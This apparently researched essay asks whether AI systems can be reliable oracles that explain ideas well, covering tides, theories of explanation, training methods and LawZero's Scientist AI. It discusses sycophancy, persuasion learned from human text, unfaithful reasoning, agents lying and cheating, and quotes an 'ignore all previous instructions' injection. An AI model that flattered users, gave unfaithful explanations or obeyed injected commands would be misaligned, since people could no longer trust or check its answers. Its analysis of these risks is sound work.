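# Can AI Systems Be Reliable Oracles That Explain Ideas Better Than Humans?

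## What an oracle is and what counts as explaining better

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People could consult an oracle that knows more than they do and still decide for themselves what to do with its answers. It would be more useful if it could also explain its answers, because someone who understands the reasons for an answer can check it and can often work out similar cases alone.

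Researchers disagree about whether AI can do this reliably, and whether it could do it better than people do for one another. Some expect today's chatbots to become reliable oracles. LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, proposes a new design called Scientist AI, which would model the world and have no goals of its own. The physicist David Deutsch has used a thought experiment to argue that a machine could predict perfectly and still explain nothing. Several writers on AI risk think a powerful oracle would be dangerous even if it only talked. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "oracle", "explain" and "better" in different senses.

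### Oracles, tools and agents

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises it, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes oracles from other powerful AI systems such as genies, which carry out a broad command and then wait for another, and sovereigns, which act on their own, possibly for very long-range ends. An oracle doesn't need general intelligence, and Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had used the word in the same sense in a 2012 paper on controlling such systems. According to the Alignment Forum, they cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems that are free to act.

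Usage varies a little. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on another reference site, treats oracles as a kind of genie and notes that writers often assume a "boxed" one, meaning a system that its builders have shut off from the world except for the channel that carries questions and answers. (Computability theorists use "oracle" for something else again: an imaginary device that solves every instance of some problem in a single step.)

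In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Agents are usually contrasted with tools, most clearly in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an early AI safety charity. Karnofsky describes both as programs that first calculate from data which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only displays the calculation, with the likely consequences and the next-best options. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one. The driver can ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver into complying would serve.

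Bostrom allows for an oracle that is only a tool, and also for one that is a full agent whose builders allow it only to answer questions. Karnofsky complained that writers on oracles, including Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, assumed that an oracle would be an agent in a box. "Oracle" therefore describes what a system is allowed to do, while "tool" and "agent" describe what drives it. The difference matters for explanation because an agent with its own aims might choose an explanation for its effect on the listener. Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014) describes the alternative, a machine that hears someone's plan and reports the major consequences, selecting its output only for how accurately it describes them. Whether a very capable system could stay like that is disputed.

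### Language models, world models and calibration

Most of the AI systems that people now ask questions are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Given the words so far, the network computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of what actually came next. Developers turn a language model into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Neither stage of training rewards truth as such. True answers tend to do well at both stages, but a common error is also easy to predict, and a pleasing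 falsehood can get a high rating.

A world model is an internal representation of how things work that lets a system predict what happens in situations it has not seen. A tide simulation that models the Moon, the Sun and the sea floor contains one, unlike a printed list of last year's tides.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. But a well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. If a program were asked at random moments whether the tide is rising or falling and always answered "50% rising", it would be close to perfectly calibrated but useless.

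### What philosophers have taken an explanation to be

A description can be true without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which accurately describes what a species looks like but doesn't explain why it looks that way. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what the guide lacks, and the question of why the tides come twice a day shows how those accounts differ.

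The standard answer, given by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, starts with gravity weakening with distance. The Moon pulls hardest on the side of the Earth that faces it, less on the Earth's centre, and least on the far side. Subtracting the pull at the centre from the other two leaves a small force towards the Moon on the near side and away from it on the far side. The ocean therefore bulges on both sides, and a coast passes through both bulges in each rotation of the Earth. The Moon orbits in the same direction as the Earth spins, so a coast needs an extra 50 minutes to catch up with it, and the full cycle lasts 24 hours and 50 minutes.

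Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern debate, held that to explain an event is to derive it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. The derivation shows that the event was to be expected. For the tides, the law is Newton's law of gravity, under which a body of mass $M$ at distance $d$ pulls with a strength of $GM/d^2$, where $G$ is a constant. The difference between the pull at the Earth's centre and the pull at its surface, one Earth radius $r$ nearer or farther, is about $2GMr/d^3$ on each side. This difference produces two tidal bulges. Less obviously, the law also implies that the Moon has a larger effect on the tides than the Sun. The Sun pulls on the Earth about 178 times as hard as the Moon does, but it is about 390 times as far away, and the stretching force is the pull multiplied by $2r/d$. The Sun's stretching force is therefore roughly 178/390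 of the Moon's, or a little under half, which agrees with NOAA's statement that the Moon's tidal pull is more than twice the Sun's.

The best-known problem for Hempel's account is that derivations also work in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a flagpole. One can derive the length of its shadow from its height and the angle of the Sun. One can also derive the height from the shadow and the same angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, an oceanographer could use a tide gauge to work out roughly where the Moon is, but the tide does not explain the Moon's position.

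James Woodward's account handles this with causes. As *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes it, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, and only by way of the first. An explanation has to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", as the explanation of the two tidal bulges does. If the Moon were half as far away, the stretching force would be eight times as strong. If there were no Moon, the Sun would still raise two tides a day, less than half the size and exactly twelve hours apart. The tides don't explain the Moon's position, because a barrage across an estuary changes the tide without moving the Moon.

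Philip Kitcher argues that explanations unify. Science advances understanding by deriving many facts from the same few patterns of argument, which leaves people fewer facts to accept without explanation. On this view, Newton's law of gravitation explains the tides because we can also use it to derive how a stone falls and how the planets orbit. Critics object that Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. We can use the same patterns of argument to derive the planets' positions today from their positions next year, but few people would say that next year's positions explain today's.

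Bas van Fraassen argued that explanation depends on the listener. Every why-question involves a contrast, "why this and not that?", and the contrast depends on who is asking. The answer to "Why two high tides and not one?" involves the bulge on the far side of the Earth, while the answer to "Why is high water later today than yesterday?" involves the Moon's orbit. Someone whose coast gets only one high tide a day, and who wants to know why the neighbours get two, needs to hear about the shape of the shoreline and the sea floor, because the two bulges don't explain the difference. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen set no limit on what may count as a relevant answer, so the positions of the planets could "explain" the hour of someone's death. The reply on van Fraassen's behalf is that current science rules such answers out. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the task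 of determining relevance to science rather than to his theory.

The accounts pull apart most visibly over the way people really forecast tides. Physical theory comes close to the actual tides but, according to LibreTexts' *Tide Prediction*, not close enough for mariners, particularly in complicated estuaries and bays. Forecasters work from local records instead. NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* gives the formula:

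$$h = H_0 + \sum f H \cos\left(at + (V_0 + u) - K\right)$$

Here $h$ is the height of the water at time $t$ and $H_0$ is its average level. The sum normally runs over 37 cosine curves, one for each important cycle in the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The speed $a$ of each curve comes from astronomy. Its size $H$ and delay $K$ come from measurements taken at that harbour over at least 30 days, and preferably a year or more. The remaining terms adjust the curve to the date.

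For Hempel, whether this calculation explains the tide would depend on whether its 37 fitted curves amount to a law, and he admitted that the line between laws and accidental regularities was "highly recalcitrant" to definition. By Woodward's standard the curves explain rather little, because they hold only while the harbour stays as it is. If the channel is dredged, someone has to measure again. Kitcher could approve of the cycles that ports share, but every port adds its own set of numbers to accept as brute fact. A captain who wants to know only why high water comes at ten past two today when it came at twenty past one yesterday may be satisfied. A superb predictor can therefore explain well or poorly, depending on which account one holds. Woodward's standard is the most useful of the four for judging an AI system, because an experimenter can apply it by asking the system what would happen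 if things were different and checking whether its answers hold up.

### Three tests

A reliable explaining oracle must meet three conditions. Its answers must be correct and its confidence accurate. Its explanations must be faithful, meaning that the reasons they give are the ones that produced the answers. They must also enable the listener to do something new, such as solve a problem the explanation did not cover.

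Suppose a program forecasts high water at a harbour by adding up the 37 curves and, when someone asks why, prints the textbook passage about the Moon and the two bulges. The forecast is excellent, and a reader could learn a good deal from the passage. But the passage had almost no part in producing the forecast, although the speeds of the curves do come from astronomy. A doctored harbour record would change the forecast and leave the passage as it was, so reading the passage is the wrong way to judge whether the forecast is sound.

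If the program prints its 37 sizes and delays, its forecast is as good as before and its reasons are now completely faithful. But they are useless to nearly everyone, because the numbers apply to one harbour and can't be used to predict what happens at another.

A different program might reason only from the two bulges and show its working. Its explanation is faithful and teaches well, because a pupil who follows it can work out that tomorrow's tide will be later and that a nearer Moon would raise a larger one. But the program will predict two tides a day even on a coast that has only one. If it does so with 99% confidence, it also fails on calibration.

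Two correct explanations of the same fact can teach different things. One NOAA page explains the tidal bulge on the side of Earth facing away from the Moon by subtracting one gravitational pull from another. A second NOAA page says the bulge forms because inertia exceeds the Moon's gravity, which is weaker on that side. Both explanations rely on that weaker pull. Only the subtraction gives a student quantities to calculate with, but a ten-year-old may well remember the inertia explanation better. The only way to settle which explanation is better for whom is to try both on real pupils and then set them new problems. Asking pupils whether they feel they understand would not settle it, because a fluent explanation can give them that feeling without enabling them to solve the problems.

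### Better than which humans?

"Better than humans" can mean better than an average person, a good teacher or the leading expert. An average person explaining the tides will probably mention the Moon, but may well struggle to explain why the ocean also bulges on the side of the Earth facing away from it. Improving on that explanation is easy, and a decent encyclopedia article already does.

The correctness of a system's answers should be judged against the leading expert's, at least if people are to consult it on questions that specialists find hard. No one is a leading expert in everything, so a system could outperform any single person across a hundred subjects and still be less accurate than the specialist in each. Experts can also be poor explainers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an account of bent starlight in terms of Einstein's field equations may be highly illuminating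 to a physicist and unintelligible to a layperson.

A fair test of an AI system's teaching compares it with a good teacher who has the same pupil, the same amount of time and the same chance to answer questions. Explaining tides better than a page of text shows less, because a page can't notice where the pupil is confused. Human performance is a less useful standard for faithfulness, because people also misreport their own reasons. A system that matched the average person might still fall well short of what a doctor or an engineer would need to rely on it.

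## The view that today's AI assistants can become general explainers

The most optimistic view is that developers can turn today's AI assistants into reliable oracles by continuing to improve them with roughly the methods they use now. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants already answer questions on almost any subject and explain their answers on request. Supporters expect that continued improvement will give everyone an explainer with expert knowledge of every field and unlimited time for each listener.

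### Who holds it

When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, chief executive Sam Altman compared two earlier models to a high school student and a college student. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was the first that "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in June 2026, sets the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Both statements come from people with a product to sell, and neither distinguishes knowing an answer from being able to explain it.

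Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, predicted at a 2025 conference that "mathematicians become priests to oracles", as Musser reports in *When AI Can Do It All*. He wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then still an open problem, whether it came from God, an oracle or the mathematician Terence Tao. In *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, an August 2026 interview in Scientific American, Yang-Hui He calls AI "the ultimate mathematical library" but expects people to remain indispensable for interpreting results and deciding which ones are interesting. He is therefore confident in AI as an oracle but leaves much of the explaining to mathematicians. Harris (2025), however, lists him among the speakers who voiced disquiet, in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*

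In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that an AI system which produces a readable proof, and not just a yes or no, gives people new techniques to study and generalise. He is responding to some of his colleagues, who want to keep AI away from certain problems because they think the point of mathematics is human understanding. Najib Idrissi, who teaches at Université Paris Cité, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he asks language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and finds them useful, but that they still need "considerable supervision". When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself.

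The best-known supporter in education is Sal Khan, whose organisation, Khan Academy, offers an AI tutor called Khanmigo. Khan predicted that AI would revolutionise schooling. By April 2026 he was telling the news site Chalkbeat why this had not happened yet, according to a headline that Watters (2026) quotes in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*.

### How an assistant comes to explain anything

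When someone asks an assistant why there are two high tides a day, the reply depends on several stages of training and on the tools developers have attached. Each stage and tool improves the explanation but also makes a new kind of error possible.

Text prediction comes first. For each word in the training text, the network pays a penalty of

$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word $w_t$ that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The training text includes textbooks, lectures and forum threads, so a network that gets better at predicting text also gets better at producing explanations, in any subject that people have written about. This is the source of an assistant's breadth. But the same text contains popular mistakes. Many people wrongly blame the Earth's daily spin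 for the tidal bulge on the far side, and a good predictor of text will give their version some probability too.

A network with only this training may respond to a question with more questions, since questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and then on ratings. In a common method, people compare two answers, $A$ and $B$, and a second network learns to give each answer a score $r$ that fits their choices:

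$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Some developers have another AI model compare the answers. After this stage, the assistant addresses the question, defines its terms and suits the answer to the person who asked.

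The weakness is that raters can only reward what looks good to them. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rated explanations of a recommender system's suggestions. They gave the highest marks to a version whose account of the user's tastes and of how the recommender worked could not have been factually correct, although the top four versions had similar scores. Longer explanations also scored higher with both human and AI raters. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI answers to programming questions often contained errors, yet users sometimes preferred them because they were well written.

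People may give higher ratings with AI explanations without feeling that they understand better. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), participants rated the performance of a dashboard that tracks students' skills almost one standard deviation higher with AI explanations than with a teacher's. Their ratings of how well they understood the dashboard's purpose hardly differed. The sample was small, and the teacher's explanations had flaws. Training a model on people's ratings can also make it sycophantic, so that it tells people what they want to hear instead of what the evidence supports.

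Developers don't need human raters to train a model on questions with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem, for example, many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Human opinion then no longer limits how good the answers can get. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Is AI Becoming a Scientific Collaborator, More Than a Tool?* describes the classic case of learning by trial and error, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero also shows that this kind of training need not improve explanation, since it was built to win games and doesn't explain its moves in words. A language model does write out its steps, but if the program checks only the final answer, it rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. Formal proofs solve this problem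 in mathematics because they are written in a language that a computer can check line by line. No program can check in the same way whether a ten-year-old will understand an explanation of the tides.

Newer assistants also write out some reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system with "built-in thinking" that responds quickly to some questions and works longer on others. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so writing intermediate steps lets it do more before it answers and detect mistakes along the way. To explain the tides, for example, it might calculate the Moon's pull at three points and find the differences before answering. People can inspect the written reasoning, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

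Finally, developers connect assistants to search engines, calculators and other programs. An assistant can then look up tomorrow's high tide instead of guessing it, and link to a page that the user can check. It can still copy errors from a bad page or misreport a good one. The explanation it gives may also be unrelated to how the answer was produced. For example, an assistant might fetch a forecast from an official tide table and add a paragraph about the two tidal bulges, even though it didn't use that explanation to get the forecast.

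### Why supporters expect assistants to explain better than people

No human expert covers more than a few fields, and Yang-Hui He points out that even neighbouring specialists in mathematics often can't follow one another. He tells of a colleague whose question about the monster group, an enormous algebraic structure, was too technical for experts to answer offhand. A language model led them to a theorem deep in an old treatise, which he says they would never have found with ordinary search tools. His essay *Mathematics* (2025) lists processing mathematical language as one of three ways AI can help, alongside proving theorems and formulating conjectures. An explainer with this range could connect someone's question in one field to an idea they have never heard of in another.

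Assistants can also fit an explanation to the listener. If van Fraassen was right that a why-question depends on what the asker wants to contrast, an assistant can ask about the contrast that a textbook writer would have to guess. It can explain the same tide to a sailor in terms of the harbour and to a physics student in terms of forces. A good human tutor does this too, but few people have one available when a question occurs to them.

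Follow-up questions matter for the same reason. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives a model a research paper and asks it questions, which he finds much better than asking for a summary. "You understand the paper very well in 5, 10 minutes," Arora said at the panel that Musser covered. But Arora already knows the field, so he knows what to ask and when a reply sounds wrong. A beginner knows neither, and may still feel they understand the paper just as well.

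The low cost of AI assistants would make all of this available to people who could never afford a tutor. *One Click Away*, a study of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, opens with the hope that AI could give every student a personal tutor. But in the study, access to Khanmigo added nothing to what pupils gained from Khan Academy's practice exercises alone, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo*.

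Some evidence for the optimists goes beyond ratings. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, after seeing an AI system's suggested answer. They got 48.5% right with the suggestion alone, 55.5% when an expert's explanation was added, and 72.5% when a language model's explanation was added instead. They also corrected 47.5% of the system's errors with the AI explanations, compared with 36.2% with the experts' explanations. But they still missed more than half of the errors, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on an oracle. The experiment also tested people only on the questions being explained, so it doesn't show that they learned anything they could use on other questions.

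### Putting into words what experts can't say

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced teacher can respond well to a child's mistake without being able to state the rule she followed. If an AI system could find the rule by watching her work, it could explain her skill better than she can. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on mathematics tutoring.

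Cho and colleagues used 700 excerpts from real online tutoring sessions with pupils in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. An earlier research team had asked expert teachers how they would have replied instead. That team had also interviewed four expert tutors about their thinking and condensed the interviews into a three-step framework: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Cho and colleagues treated this framework as the best account experts could give of their own skill.

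They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to extract the thinking process of expert teachers. In one version, they gave it no tutoring sessions, so it had to rely on its training. In another, they gave it 320 excerpts with the novices' and the experts' replies, and did not restrict the form of its guidance. In a third, they gave it the same excerpts but required exactly three steps. The free-form guidance had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and having the pupil try again.

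To test whether the guidance helped people, the researchers recruited adults online who had never tutored mathematics. Each saw one set of guidance or none, studied three worked examples, and wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o graded every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The researchers averaged the two grades and measured how far each novice scored below the experts who had answered the same pupils.

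| Guidance | Novice tutors | Points behind the experts (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
| GPT-4o, no excerpts | 85 | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| GPT-4o, excerpts, three steps required | 94 | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| Interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| GPT-4o, excerpts, free form | 91 | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

Novices with the free-form guidance scored about as well as the experts, although the interval is too wide to establish that they were equal. These novices scored 0.52 points higher than those who had the experts' own framework, a statistically significant difference. The excerpts mattered, since the guidance that GPT-4o wrote without them did no better than the interviews.

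The gain was almost entirely in caring, where the free-form group beat the interview group by 0.82 points. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on usefulness. About 60% of the free-form group's replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose guidance GPT-4o had written without excerpts. The interview framework mentions encouragement only as one entry in a long list of options. GPT-4o had picked out something that experts do but their framework barely mentions, which fits Polanyi's remark, though it is a fairly modest piece of hidden expertise.

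In a companion experiment, GPT-4o both wrote and graded the replies. It scored replies written with the free-form guidance 0.25 points higher than those written with the interview framework and 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies. Generic tips on correcting students, taken from two college teaching sites, did about as well overall as the free-form guidance. The free-form guidance produced more useful replies than the tips, but one set of tips produced more caring ones.

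GPT-4o did most of the grading, so its favoring warm phrasing could have skewed the results. The researchers had eight people with tutoring experience grade 40 replies without knowing which condition each came from. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less well on usefulness (0.54), which matters more for teaching. Grades from another company's model, xAI's Grok, showed similar patterns. But no pupils read the replies, so we don't know whether children would have learned more from them.

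GPT-4o also drew its guidance from what experts had already done. The experiment supports the claim that an assistant can put existing human skill into words. Explaining something no expert can do would be different, because the assistant would have no expert behaviour to learn from.

### What the view has to assume

Supporters have to assume that more training and better feedback will remove errors and flattery without a new design. There is some evidence for this. When Cho and colleagues repeated the companion experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from March 2024, its guidance did worse than the experts' framework, but two Claude models from late 2025 succeeded. According to the BBC, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to be more honest as well as more accurate. Some supporters, such as Arora and the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton, even expect AI to go beyond human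 knowledge, Skuse reports in *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?*.

Explainers can also be trained on better feedback. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people had to tell human writing from AI writing with the help of an explanation. When the text was AI-generated, they were right 65.3% of the time if the explanation pointed to typical features of AI prose, but only 37.3% of the time, below chance, if it pointed to features of human prose. Yet an AI judge choosing between explanations for these texts preferred the unhelpful kind in 83.6% of cases. The researchers therefore trained their explainer on a simulation of the decisions people make after reading an explanation, rewarding it for correct decisions instead of a judge's approval.

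That method works because the researchers knew which texts were AI-generated. But nobody knows in advance the answers to the questions people would most want to ask an oracle, and a rater who can't spot an error will keep rewarding it. Developers could use other AI models to look for the errors. Idrissi does this but warns that the models' mistakes aren't independent, so several models may approve the same bad argument.

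## The view that an AI built only to model the world can be a trustworthy oracle

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that today's training methods can produce an oracle people can trust. In June 2025 he founded LawZero in Montreal to build an alternative called Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and propose facts that would explain it, without being rewarded for pleasing users.

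*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of this design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reworked it and added a mathematical argument that its answers would be accurate. LawZero has not yet built the full system, so the case for it rests mostly on that argument.

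### Why imitation and approval spoil an oracle

In an example from the 2025 proposal, a language model's training text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". The model learns that people sometimes write this, but not whether they are right. If 30% of writers would continue a passage that way, a perfect predictor of text gives the sentence a probability of 30%, whatever the chance that AI will surpass humans. Instructing the model to make only true statements doesn't solve the problem, because people who have promised to tell the truth still lie or make mistakes, and a model that imitates them accurately will too.

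People also write for a purpose, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on human text learns how people persuade and manoeuvre along with the facts. Even the confidence expressed in the text is an unreliable guide to what is true. A football pundit may hedge to protect their reputation, while someone who knows nothing about football is sure that the team with the star player will win.

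Training for approval also makes models sycophantic. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes this sycophancy to rewarding a model for the effect its answers have on people. Bengio also worries about AI agents working towards goals that nobody gave them, and discusses recent incidents of this in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

An assistant could still be reliable, since later training can correct many errors, at least where developers can check the answers.

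### A world model and a machine for questioning it

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the observations, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The world model doesn't pick a winner. It gives each theory $T$ a weight:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)} \times P(D \mid T)$$

Here $D$ is the data and $L(T)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the theory $T$. The first factor is larger for shorter theories, so a theory that takes ten bits fewer than a rival starts out about a thousand times as probable. The second factor is larger for theories that make the data more likely.

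The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose two equally simple theories about a new drug fit the evidence equally well, and one puts the chance of serious harm at 90% while the other puts it at 2%. The average is 46%. Ordinary training would reward a network just as much for settling on either theory as for averaging them, so the network might report 2% with no sign of doubt.

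Bengio and his co-authors separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could use the rules to generate as many practice games as its computers allowed, so it was not limited to records of human games. The inference machine would similarly train on examples that the world model generates. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it should, because AlphaGo's programmers could supply the exact rules, whereas Scientist AI would have to infer how the world works. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that methods of this kind have generally done worse when the system has to learn its own model.

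The proposal also gives a reason to expect theories that people can read, because short theories resemble the compact causal accounts that scientists write. Limited computing power is another reason. In principle, quantum physics covers the behaviour of large molecules, but the calculations are far too long, so a system with limited computing power will predict better with the cruder concepts of chemistry. When it deals with whole organisms, it will predict better still with the concepts of biology.

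In the 2026 version, a single network called the Predictor estimates probabilities directly, and causal theories are among the hypotheses it weighs. The world model is mostly implicit in the network, and a second component, the Explainer, extracts the parts relevant to a question. Both versions assume that a system can learn causes from records without doing its own experiments, which not everyone accepts.

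### Contextualization

Before training, a program would sort the data into two kinds of record, a step LawZero calls contextualization. A factual record contains a measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven theorem. A communication act records that a particular source said something, and where and when.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, which would explain why objects fall without gravity. An ordinary language model would learn to produce such sentences. The contextualized data records only that the claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating. Whether the claim itself is true becomes a latent variable, something the system can't observe and has to infer. The Predictor should give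 the claim almost no probability, because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.

The difference would matter most if false claims were common. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with flat-Earth pages. Each new page would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat that the Earth is flat, and would make the error harder to correct. A contextualized system would mainly learn more about the people who write such pages.

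Text that makes no claim is treated the same way. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" must be one or the other. This might also weaken a common attack on assistants, in which someone hides a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a document. The Predictor would treat the command as something somebody wrote rather than as an instruction to follow.

### The Predictor

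The Predictor takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$, and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true given $x$. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A language model can also assign a probability to that sentence, but it is the probability of those words occurring, so it would change if the forecast were reworded with the same meaning.

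Training pushes $Q$ towards the posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives once all the data are in:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

$P_0$ is the prior, which favours simple causal theories, and $D_n$ is the contextualized dataset of $n$ records. The training objective would measure the distance between $Q$ and the posterior, reaching zero only when they agreed on every question. Under a rule called consequence-invariance, training would never reward the Predictor for its answers' effects on the world.

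Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because only the prior, the data and the model's limits determine its answers. It can still be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes), and warns that rewarding true answers may not produce honest systems.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for realistic questions. Estimating how likely grass is to be wet if it has rained is fairly easy. Working backwards from wet grass to rain means adding up every other way the grass could have got wet, including sprinklers and melting snow, and the number of combinations of causes grows exponentially. Comparing two explanations is easier, because multiplying each one's prior probability by how well it predicts the data gives their relative weights. The 2025 proposal would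 use this to train generative flow networks, which learn to propose explanations in proportion to their weights. If one explanation has three times the weight of another, training adjusts the network until it proposes the first three times as often. A network that got all these proportions right would have the correct probabilities without anyone adding up the alternatives.

The Predictor would be trained from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could still match a language model's knowledge of text, because someone could ask it how likely a given word is to come next in a passage. They say an implementation would have to achieve this, and they haven't tested it.

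### The Explainer

The Predictor can answer at once, in a single pass through the network, or it can reason first. In the second case, the Explainer proposes latent statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor judges how likely each is to be true, draws truth values for them at those probabilities, and answers the question under each combination. The final answer is the average over $K$ such draws:

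$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k)$$

where $z_k$ is one set of statements with their truth values.

Suppose someone asks whether an unfamiliar port will have two high tides tomorrow. The Explainer proposes the statement "The shape of the sea floor here suppresses one of the two tides". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. It puts the chance of two high tides at 0.05 if the statement is true and 0.99 if it is false. With enough draws, the average comes to 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.71. The system can return the statement with this number, so the user learns what the uncertainty depends on and what to look up.

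By the laws of probability, a perfectly consistent Predictor would have answered 0.71 immediately, whatever statements the Explainer chose. The Explainer adds no evidence, but it helps because a real network's quick guesses are inconsistent. If the immediate answer had been 0.99, the gap between 0.99 and 0.71 would reveal an error that training could reduce. But if the Predictor is wrong about the sea floor, the reasoned answer will be wrong too.

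The same method applies to longer arguments. If asked whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might sketch a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each step is to hold. An argument with five steps, each 95% likely to hold if the earlier ones do, has only about a 77% chance of holding as a whole. A reader who found every step convincing might easily be more confident than that.

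Fornasiere and colleagues say that the component that proposes explanations need not be trustworthy, as long as a neutral estimator checks its proposals. Idrissi has language models check one another, but they may make the same mistakes. The Predictor would be trained on a different objective from an assistant's, which might make it a more independent critic.

The explanations would still be incomplete. The 2025 proposal compares the inference machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but also makes quick judgments about it that she can't put into words. A user could ask for more detail about any part of an explanation, but every chain of reasons would eventually end in a number from a neural network. That network might also hold knowledge that never appears in its stated reasons.

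The design also does not select explanations for how well they teach. The Explainer searches for statements that improve the Predictor's predictions, and such a statement may mean nothing to a ten-year-old. Training the Predictor on whether readers understood would reward it for the effects of its answers, which consequence-invariance forbids. Separate software would therefore probably have to fit explanations to the listener.

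### Why the truth of X must be among the explanations of "A said X"

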